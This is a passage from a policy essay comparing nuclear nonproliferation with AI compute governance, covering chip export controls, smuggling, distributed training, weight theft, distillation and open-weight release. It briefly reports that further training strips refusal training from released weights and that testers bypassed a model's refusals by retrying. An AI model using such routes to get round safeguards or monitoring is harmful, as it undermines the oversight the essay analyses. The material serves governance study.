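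This fits with a fast fall in the computation needed, but it can't confirm the sixfold rate without a figure for how much computation an equally capable model would have taken a year earlier. The word "most" in the statement also leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

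At 40 per cent of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about two days, so a single training run of that size doesn't explain why it is so large. Companies also need chips for experiments, later stages of training and answering customers. A site with 10,000 H100s could do the same run in about 290 days if its owner knew how Anthropic trains its models. By that measure, a site near the limit of what can be detected could already train a model that was at the frontier in 2026.

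The LessWrong user was pessimistic about agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One such plan would let developers publish their better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If a frontier model can be trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, smaller clusters outside the monitoring system may already be large enough to do so. This criticism is fair for a plan with a high limit, but lowering the limit means looking for smaller sites, which satellites are bad at detecting.

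Some people in the companies now want to measure ability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training and before the later ones. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He thinks pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. It has a further problem for a foreign government, because a loss figure has no physical footprint. Outsiders can see a cooling tower from orbit, but they have to get the loss from the company or test the model themselves.

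### Training across several sites

Developers have usually preferred to keep all the chips for a training run in one place so that the connections between them are fast. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how this is changing.

In distributed training, one organisation runs the work across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. The largest runs already needed well over 100 MW by 2025, and it can be easier to get that much electricity at several sites than at one. The companies did not split the work to keep it secret. In decentralised training, many contributors lend chips over the internet. In its purest form, no central body coordinates them, but nobody had achieved this at the time of writing.

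In both arrangements, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites periodically combine what their copies have learned. Newer methods let them do this much less often and can cut communication by up to a factor of 500, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough. Start-ups have trained models of about 10 billion parameters this way, using chips on different continents. Those models did worse on tests than others of similar size, though the start-ups were mainly trying to show that such training could be done.

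Decentralised training is harder to detect because satellite images and electricity records reveal sites one at a time. If a developer divides 10,000 chips among ten sites, each draws about 1 MW and has cooling like a hospital's. An inspector who found one would see a small data centre, with little to show that it was part of a larger training run. A developer could also rent chips and split a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a modest job. Kryś and colleagues doubt that anyone could connect these jobs unless the companies shared information. Decentralised training would also leave no obvious place to switch off the run.

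Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers could train frontier-scale models on scattered hardware and so avoid rules that rely on finding large clusters. Rahman recommends countering this with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration thresholds for both the memory and the computing power of a cluster.

Splitting up a training run doesn't reduce the computation it needs. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each still use 10,000 chips and 10 MW in total, and usually somewhat more, because training over slow connections is less efficient. A developer who spreads chips over ten buildings may avoid detection by satellite, but still has to obtain all 10,000 chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful.

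## Controlling the inputs: nuclear supplies and AI chips

A government that can't find a hidden centrifuge plant or data centre can still try to restrict sales of the equipment such a site needs. This works best when only a few suppliers make the equipment and buyers have no good substitute. It also requires sellers to know who their real customers are, which has been the weak point with both centrifuges and chips.

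### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The group's account of its rules, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes two lists of goods.

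The Trigger List, first published in 1978, covers nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Selling one of these items triggers a requirement for safeguards in the buyer's country. Since 1992 a buyer without nuclear weapons has had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not only on what it imports.

The second list exists because Iraq had bought industrial goods that nobody controlled and used them to build items on the Trigger List. In 1992 the group responded with a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. It had 67 categories, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives machine tools and lasers as examples. In 2004 the group added a "catch-all" rule, which lets governments stop goods on neither list if they may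 be going to a weapons programme.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and no central office enforces them. Each government decides on its own exports, and the group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Members tell each other when they refuse a sale, so that the buyer can't simply turn to another member. Refusals are rare, and almost all have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Although the group decides by consensus, it made an exception for India in 2008.

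Countries outside the group have complained that it makes rules for them without their participation and keeps useful technology from them. Hatz reports the same objection to chip controls, which would also depend on a club of advanced states and could deepen global inequality.

### How the Khan network got round the controls

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm affiliated with URENCO, the European enrichment consortium. According to The Dispatch (2021), he stole centrifuge drawings there, went home and ran Pakistan's secret purchasing abroad, exploiting weak European and Japanese export controls. He later used the same contacts to sell centrifuges to other countries.

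According to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Khan made his first major sale in 1987, to Iran. In the mid-1990s the network sent Iran 500 older centrifuges, which together could have enriched only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 better centrifuges, enough for roughly ten bombs a year. Each centrifuge had about 100 different components, so the network had to find around a million parts.

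The network spread the work so that no supplier had to make a whole centrifuge. Workshops in Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and elsewhere imported metal and machinery and made particular parts. They shipped these to Dubai with false end-user certificates, the documents that identify the final user to the exporting government. The network repackaged the parts there and sent them on to Libya.

The best-known workshop, SCOPE in Malaysia, made about 15 per cent of Libya's parts. Its parent company said that a Dubai firm had ordered 14 kinds of semi-finished component for $3.4 million without explaining what they were for. The company also said it had no duty to tell the government about such exports beyond routine customs procedures (The Washington Times, 2004). Malaysian investigators cleared SCOPE (Taipei Times, 2008). Malaysia had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not belong to the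 suppliers' group. Membership would not have been enough to stop the network, because it also recruited suppliers inside member countries. Most of the machinery for a factory where Libya could make its own parts came from Europe.

Intelligence agencies, rather than customs officers, exposed the network. The Americans had at least partly penetrated it by 2000. In October 2003 the German-owned ship *BBC China*, on its way from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto. According to one account in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. The five containers held about 25,000 centrifuge parts from SCOPE. The CIA and Britain's MI6 approached the Malaysian police only on 10 November, more than a month later, according to the Inspector General of Police (2004). Libya renounced its weapons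 programme that December, and Khan confessed on television early in 2004.

Analysts disagree about how much harm the network did. Albright and Hinderstein think that Iran would probably not have mastered centrifuges without it, and that Libya could have had a working plant in four or five years. RUSI's commentary is more doubtful, noting that much of Libya's equipment barely left its crates, that some of Khan's goods were so bad he had to replace them, and that Libya lacked people who could use the equipment. This fits Montgomery's argument that the stolen design slowed its recipients.

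The prices suggest that export controls did some good even when they failed. The CIA believed that Khan had charged Libya $100 million, and the Libyans, when confronted, said they had thought the figure was $200 million. A country that could have bought openly would have paid less and got better machines.

### Who makes AI chips

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips and outsource the manufacturing, usually to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest parts of the circuit onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory.

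The supply of nuclear goods has never been as concentrated as the supply of AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers. The paper also points out that newcomers would struggle to enter the chip business, since EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

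Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Governments could therefore track every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre and, as a last resort, halt production at the few plants that make them. Of the eight proposed AI agreements Koopmanschap and Barten examined, seven include a registry of chip locations and only three include export controls on the chips.

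That claim is about what is technically possible, and the politics are harder. The key companies are in several countries, so the United States has to get help from their governments or apply its own law abroad, and it does both. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. Under the American foreign direct product rule, some goods made abroad with American technology need an American licence.

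### How far chips resemble uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium, since both are long, expensive processes that outsiders can monitor. They compare chips to uranium but concede that the match is inexact. Chips process data, so they are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

Nuclear suppliers restrict both centrifuges and the uranium that goes into them, so a buyer who obtains one still needs the other. Much of the data used to train AI models is text that anyone can collect, so supply controls on AI depend almost entirely on restricting chips.

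Chips have the qualities that make uranium controllable on paper. They are hard to make, easy to count, and their speed is easy to measure, so a government can set a limit in number of chips much as the IAEA sets one in kilograms. But chips emit no radiation, so customs officers have no equivalent of a radiation detector for finding them, and inspectors can't track them with the isotope measurements they use for uranium.

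Like AI chips, the centrifuge parts on the *BBC China* were not radioactive, so the difference between nuclear supplies and chips is smaller than it seems. Those parts are probably the fairest comparison for chips, and they crossed several borders without trouble.

The volume of chips is a bigger problem. A site near the limit of what satellites can recognise needs only about one in 2,000 of the frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, so a tracking system would have to detect very small losses. Most chip buyers are businesses with ordinary uses for them, whereas few companies have an innocent reason to order a centrifuge rotor.

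A developer can rent chips in another country, train a model on them and download the result. This has no good nuclear parallel, because a state that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium still has to bring the product home through customs.

Controls on AI chips have one advantage over nuclear controls because chips become outdated quickly. Highly enriched uranium made in the 1950s would still work in a bomb, while a chip from 2020 is already far behind the best. A country that loses access to new chips falls behind within a few years, at least in computing power.

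### American export rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China and also restricted chip-making equipment. The chip rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections, including the H800, on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models. A year later BIS stopped considering connection speed, which brought the H800 under the controls.

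Policy has gone back and forth since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licences and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) nevertheless describes a long-term trend towards tighter control. Chip buyers and foreign governments have had to plan around rules that one country keeps changing, whereas any change to the nuclear lists requires the agreement of 48 governments.

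### Smuggling, and the hearing of December 2026

The Center for a New American Security, a think-tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to settle whether the controls were working, because the lowest figure would supply one medium-sized data centre and the highest could support a serious competitor to the American companies.

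In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China and other forbidden destinations. Its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, a deception similar to those used by Khan's network.

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly admitted the smuggling for the first time before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's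 data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not on what scale. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and could not control where chips went after it sold them. Senators from both parties were openly sceptical, partly because Huang had not disclosed a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

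Even if Huang is right about the law, his defence exposes a weakness in export controls, which rely on the seller to vet the buyer even though the seller makes money from the sale. SCOPE's owners gave much the same explanation for the centrifuge parts, saying they had filled an order and did not know where the parts were going.

### Chips that report where they are

One proposed remedy is to have chips prove their location after the sale. In a method that Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described in 2024, a trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server measures the time t between sending the message and getting the answer. If signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no further away than

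d = v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so if a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip must be within 1,000 km. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in Shanghai, which is nearly four times as far away. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the server.

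The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed software that could check a chip's location, but customers would choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably would not. A mandatory system would have to treat it as a warning sign when a chip fails to report its location, although this may also happen because the chip has broken or because its owner keeps it off the internet for security.

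The idea also has a commercial cost, because buyers who come to distrust American chips have another reason to buy Chinese ones. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether one of its chips contained tracking or remote shut-down functions. Nvidia said it did not.

### Renting chips abroad

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia without revealing that the customer using it is in Beijing. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). For years, the export rules had dealt mainly with where chips were physically sent.

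According to BIS (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers chips that a data centre first uses for something else and later rents to such companies.

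"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 760 H100s. At the speeds chips reach in practice, that many H100s would take more than a year to complete a run of 10^25 operations.

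The limit is low enough to matter, and far below the size of site that satellites can find. The likely gap is in how the rule adds chips together. It counts data centres jointly if they are networked to work as a unit, but it is less clear about a customer who rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies and combines the results itself, as in distributed training. Morrison Foerster says the industry should comment on both the threshold and the counting method.

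The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Nobody yet knows how well the rule will work, and much will depend on whether cloud companies can identify the ultimate parent of a customer that has reason to hide it.

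### China's own chips

None of these measures applies to chips that China makes for itself. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines. It makes fairly advanced chips by passing the silicon through older machines several times, which costs more and produces more defective chips. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was making millions. China has probably raised its output since then, and if the report about Z.ai's 1-gigawatt data centre is right, Chinese factories can now make enough chips to fill a very large site.

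Some of Huawei's earlier supply came from TSMC, the company that the controls were supposed to keep out of its reach. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC traced the chip to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying that company. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei.

Export controls may be speeding up Chinese production. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that the American rules gave others a reason to build a supply chain with no American inputs. They suggested that controls on computing power might affect when a country gets a given ability more than whether it gets it. Chinese companies would surely want their own chips anyway, but the controls guarantee them customers who can't easily buy the better foreign product.

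The EUV machine is the hardest part of chipmaking to copy. Kemp found that almost any state could build a simple centrifuge with its own industry, but the same is not true of an EUV machine. Still, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team included former ASML engineers, who brought the kind of practical knowledge that Khan's stolen drawings lacked.

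## Copying: why a stolen design is not a bomb but stolen weights are a model

Khan's stolen drawings showed Pakistan how to build centrifuges, but Pakistan still had to build and run thousands of them before it had material for a bomb. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model has the finished product and needs only computers to run it.

Suppose that designing a bomb costs D, and that the fissile material and construction cost M for each one. A state that wants n bombs pays

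D + n × M

If the state steals the design, it saves D and still has to pay n × M. For AI, let T be the cost of developing and training a model, and R the cost of the computers that run one copy. Running n copies costs

T + n × R

Stealing the weights saves T. The two formulas have the same shape, but M is most of the cost of a few bombs, while T is most of the cost of a few running copies.

### The Nth Country Experiment

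In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, set out to learn how hard it is for a newcomer to design a bomb. American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state might build a bomb next. Livermore asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to play the part of that country, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025).

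David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work that spring. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to design a weapon with a militarily significant explosion, so that even a few would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs. They could use published literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but had to avoid classified information. They also had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because an experienced designer's facial expression could have given them a hint.

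Livermore expected the experiment to last a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of work. It produced a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a lorry. After the final briefing, the veteran weapons designer James Frank told the physicists that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The physicists worked from library books, but they needed security clearances because their design was "born secret". The government still withholds most of the details.

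The physicists' report also estimated what the Nth country would have to spend, mostly on making plutonium. The plants would cost about $60 million to build (more than half a billion in today's dollars) and another $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Stealing a finished design would have saved the country three person-years of work but none of that money.

The design may not have worked. Nobody built it, and the Nuclear Museum notes that some experts question the physicists' confidence. The report includes a critique by reviewers F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, but the government has blacked out much of it. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The Soviet Union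 had a detailed description of a bomb from its spies and still needed a huge industrial effort to build one.

None of these doubts is about whether a country needs the plutonium. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the biggest barrier to a bomb, though it also thinks design information deserves protection. Centrifuges have made M cheaper since 1967, if Kemp is right about what a small plant costs.

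### What it takes to store and run a model

Practical skill is less of a barrier for someone who steals a model. The weights contain the results of the developer's skill, and the thief can use them without understanding how the developer produced them.

The size of the file depends on the number of weights, N, and the number of bits that store each one, b:

size in bytes = N × b / 8

Developers often store each weight in 16 or 8 bits, but software can round weights to about 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes (GB), less than many video games. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At 4 bits, it would take up about 1,400 GB, which fits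 on a portable disk and could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over three hours.

Running a model is harder than storing it, because the computer has to keep the weights in fast memory. One of the best gaming graphics cards has 32 GB, enough for the 27-billion-weight model. High-end home computers have at most 128 GB, according to *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter on running AI at home, so some enthusiasts link several together. Kimi K3 would need at least 11 of these computers. Its users are more likely to rent a server, which is still an ordinary expense for a business.

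The models that fit on these machines have improved quickly. jhammant's *The LLM Time Machine* compares models on a single home machine. The best one in September 2024 took up 41 GB and scored 49 on a test of graduate-level science questions. By April 2026, a 14 GB model scored 88. The hardware was the same, and the gain came from better models, much as better methods shrink training runs.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

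People can download a fairly good open-weight model without stealing anything. Researchers measure how far these models trail the frontier by how long ago the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, had the same ability. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

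| Published | What the researchers compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Open-weight models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | General ability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking and other cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
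| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a clear trend. On AISI's own tests, though, the gap in cyber skills has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found for most of 2025. Four months can still be a substantial difference when models improve this fast. Epoch AI compares the gap in May 2026 to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

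Epoch AI warns that the true lag is probably somewhat longer, especially for small models, which developers are more likely to tune for particular tests. The estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Even so, a one-year gap would be short by nuclear standards. Home users may keep catching up too. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single gaming card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2, one of the best open-weight models of mid-2026. He expects this to be a new, more efficient model, since GLM-5.2 is far too big for the card.

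### Stealing the weights

Anyone who wants a frontier model without waiting has to take it from the company that made it. RAND, an American research institute, has published a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights. At level 3, a company can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic on this scale. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below it. Either rating means that a determined state could probably break in, so the difference matters little for a comparison with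 nuclear weapons.

A theft of model weights might also go unnoticed, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. If someone stole 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, the owner's stock would be 25 kg short.

In early 2023 Meta tried to limit who had the weights of its first Llama model by giving them only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people who had downloaded the weights still had them.

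### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor can get part of a model's ability without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from doing it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. According to the report, they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

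Anthropic later told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to Lawfare. Lawfare adds that Google and OpenAI had made similar complaints in February. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. Limiting access to the best models did not fully protect them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation from its most capable class of models.

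These claims come from the companies' American competitors and from a government that wants to stay ahead of China. Anthropic can see how many questions a rival asked but not how much the answers improved the rival's model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole Chinese industry. The agencies' figure is billions of tokens, whereas the main stage of training a frontier model uses trillions. Most of the text these models learned from must therefore have come from elsewhere, but the agencies may still be right, because a few good examples late in training can have a large effect.

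Distillation is a weaker form of copying than theft, because it produces only an imitation of the original and the imitator still needs chips to train it. Anthropic argues that this need for chips is a reason to keep export controls, which it has long supported. The original developer may also notice the copying, because every question goes through its servers. Still, nuclear technology has no equivalent, since buying electricity from a nuclear power station doesn't teach anyone how to enrich uranium.

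### Why nobody can recall a release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these controls when it publishes the weights, as AISI explains. The model can then run offline on a private machine, so the developer gets no record of what anyone asks it. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training. In AISI's tests, one leading open-weight model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

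*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, check or restrict how people use a model after training. Commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. But Ansari rates the methods only for models run through those providers, not for models people run on their own hardware. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

To recall a model, a government would have to find every copy, and any it missed could be copied again. Nuclear weapons are easier to get rid of. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and a country that gives up its fissile material can't make another bomb until it gets more. Published bomb designs are as permanent as published weights, and nobody could have recalled Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb after *The Progressive* printed it. But readers would still have needed fissile material to build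 a bomb, so the article's permanence mattered much less than that of published weights.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible but not necessarily harmful. Companies and researchers can run an open-weight model without sending private data to its developer, adapt it to their own work and rely on it staying the same. Safety researchers need access to weights for some of their experiments. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers can change tactics within a week, which a hospital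 can't do.

Papadatos's argument is the stronger one when a model is good enough at hacking to help an amateur. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders can use the same model, but they have to get the fix onto every computer.

A government that wants to prevent a dangerous release therefore has to act before it happens. In August 2026, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models did not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web. Governments can at least use the lag between closed and open-weight models to prepare. For cyber skills, AISI's estimate suggests that defenders may have about four to seven months after a closed model shows a dangerous ability before anyone can download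 a similar model. AISI does not assume that open-weight models will match the latest large jumps on the same schedule.

### How much power a copy gives its holder

A copy of the weights doesn't make its owner as powerful as the company that trained the model. The owner also needs n × R, and that gets expensive when n is large. Suppose a company runs an open-weight model for customers who use 40 trillion tokens a day, and each token involves 50 billion weights. At 2 × N operations per token, the work comes to

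40 × 10^12 × 2 × 50 × 10^9 = 4 × 10^24 operations a day

An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so the work would occupy roughly 115,000 H100s. A real service might need fewer, because software can reuse its work when customers send the same text repeatedly. But a service of this size would still need large data centres, so a thief with a few servers could not match it.

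Large groups of AI agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, also need a lot of chips, though perhaps fewer than people expect. Running 10,000 agents that each write 50 tokens a second with the same model takes 5 × 10^16 operations a second, or about 125 H100s at the same rate. The real number would be higher, because chips work much less efficiently when writing answers than when training, and agents also read a great deal. Ten times as many chips would be 1,250 H100s. A site of that size is expensive but too small for satellites to find reliably, so for agents the reply is only partly right.

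The developer also has the means to build the next model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the developer of the GLM models) combined. Stolen weights give a competitor one model and only a few clues about how to make a better one. If the best models keep improving, the stolen one will be ordinary within a year or so.

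The danger of a stolen copy depends heavily on who has it. A government with its own data centres could use stolen weights almost as widely as the original developer. The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end computing power for AI and China 14 per cent, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. Even China's share would be enough to run a great many copies. A criminal group could run far fewer, but might need only one to find a way into a hospital's network.

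A state becomes dangerous as soon as it has one nuclear bomb, because a single bomb can destroy a city, but a single copy of a current AI model on a home computer can do nothing comparable. Controls on chips can therefore still limit how much someone does with stolen or published weights, even though they can't recover the weights.

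## Telling permitted from forbidden use

Controls on chips can limit how much AI someone runs, but they don't distinguish a hospital from an army. Most governments would want rules that don't restrict hospitals, so whoever enforces the rules has to be able to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

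### Which weapons governments have managed to limit

Nearly all weapons technology has civilian uses too, so dual use alone can't explain why governments have limited some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while a military drone may look like a commercial one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

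If military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely. If the technology is widely used, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspector checking that a drone factory makes no armed drones may also learn how the country builds the power systems for all its other drones. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail where both problems occur.

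| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range rockets after 1970) | Limits with little or no inspection (warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Limits with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | Worst prospects (drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft after 1970) |

They tested this on 24 weapons technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time. Of the five cases in the worst category, only biological weapons produced an agreement. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, is a weak exception because it has no inspectorate.

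Permitted and forbidden spacecraft became harder to tell apart between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In the 1960s, American intelligence was confident that it could distinguish a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

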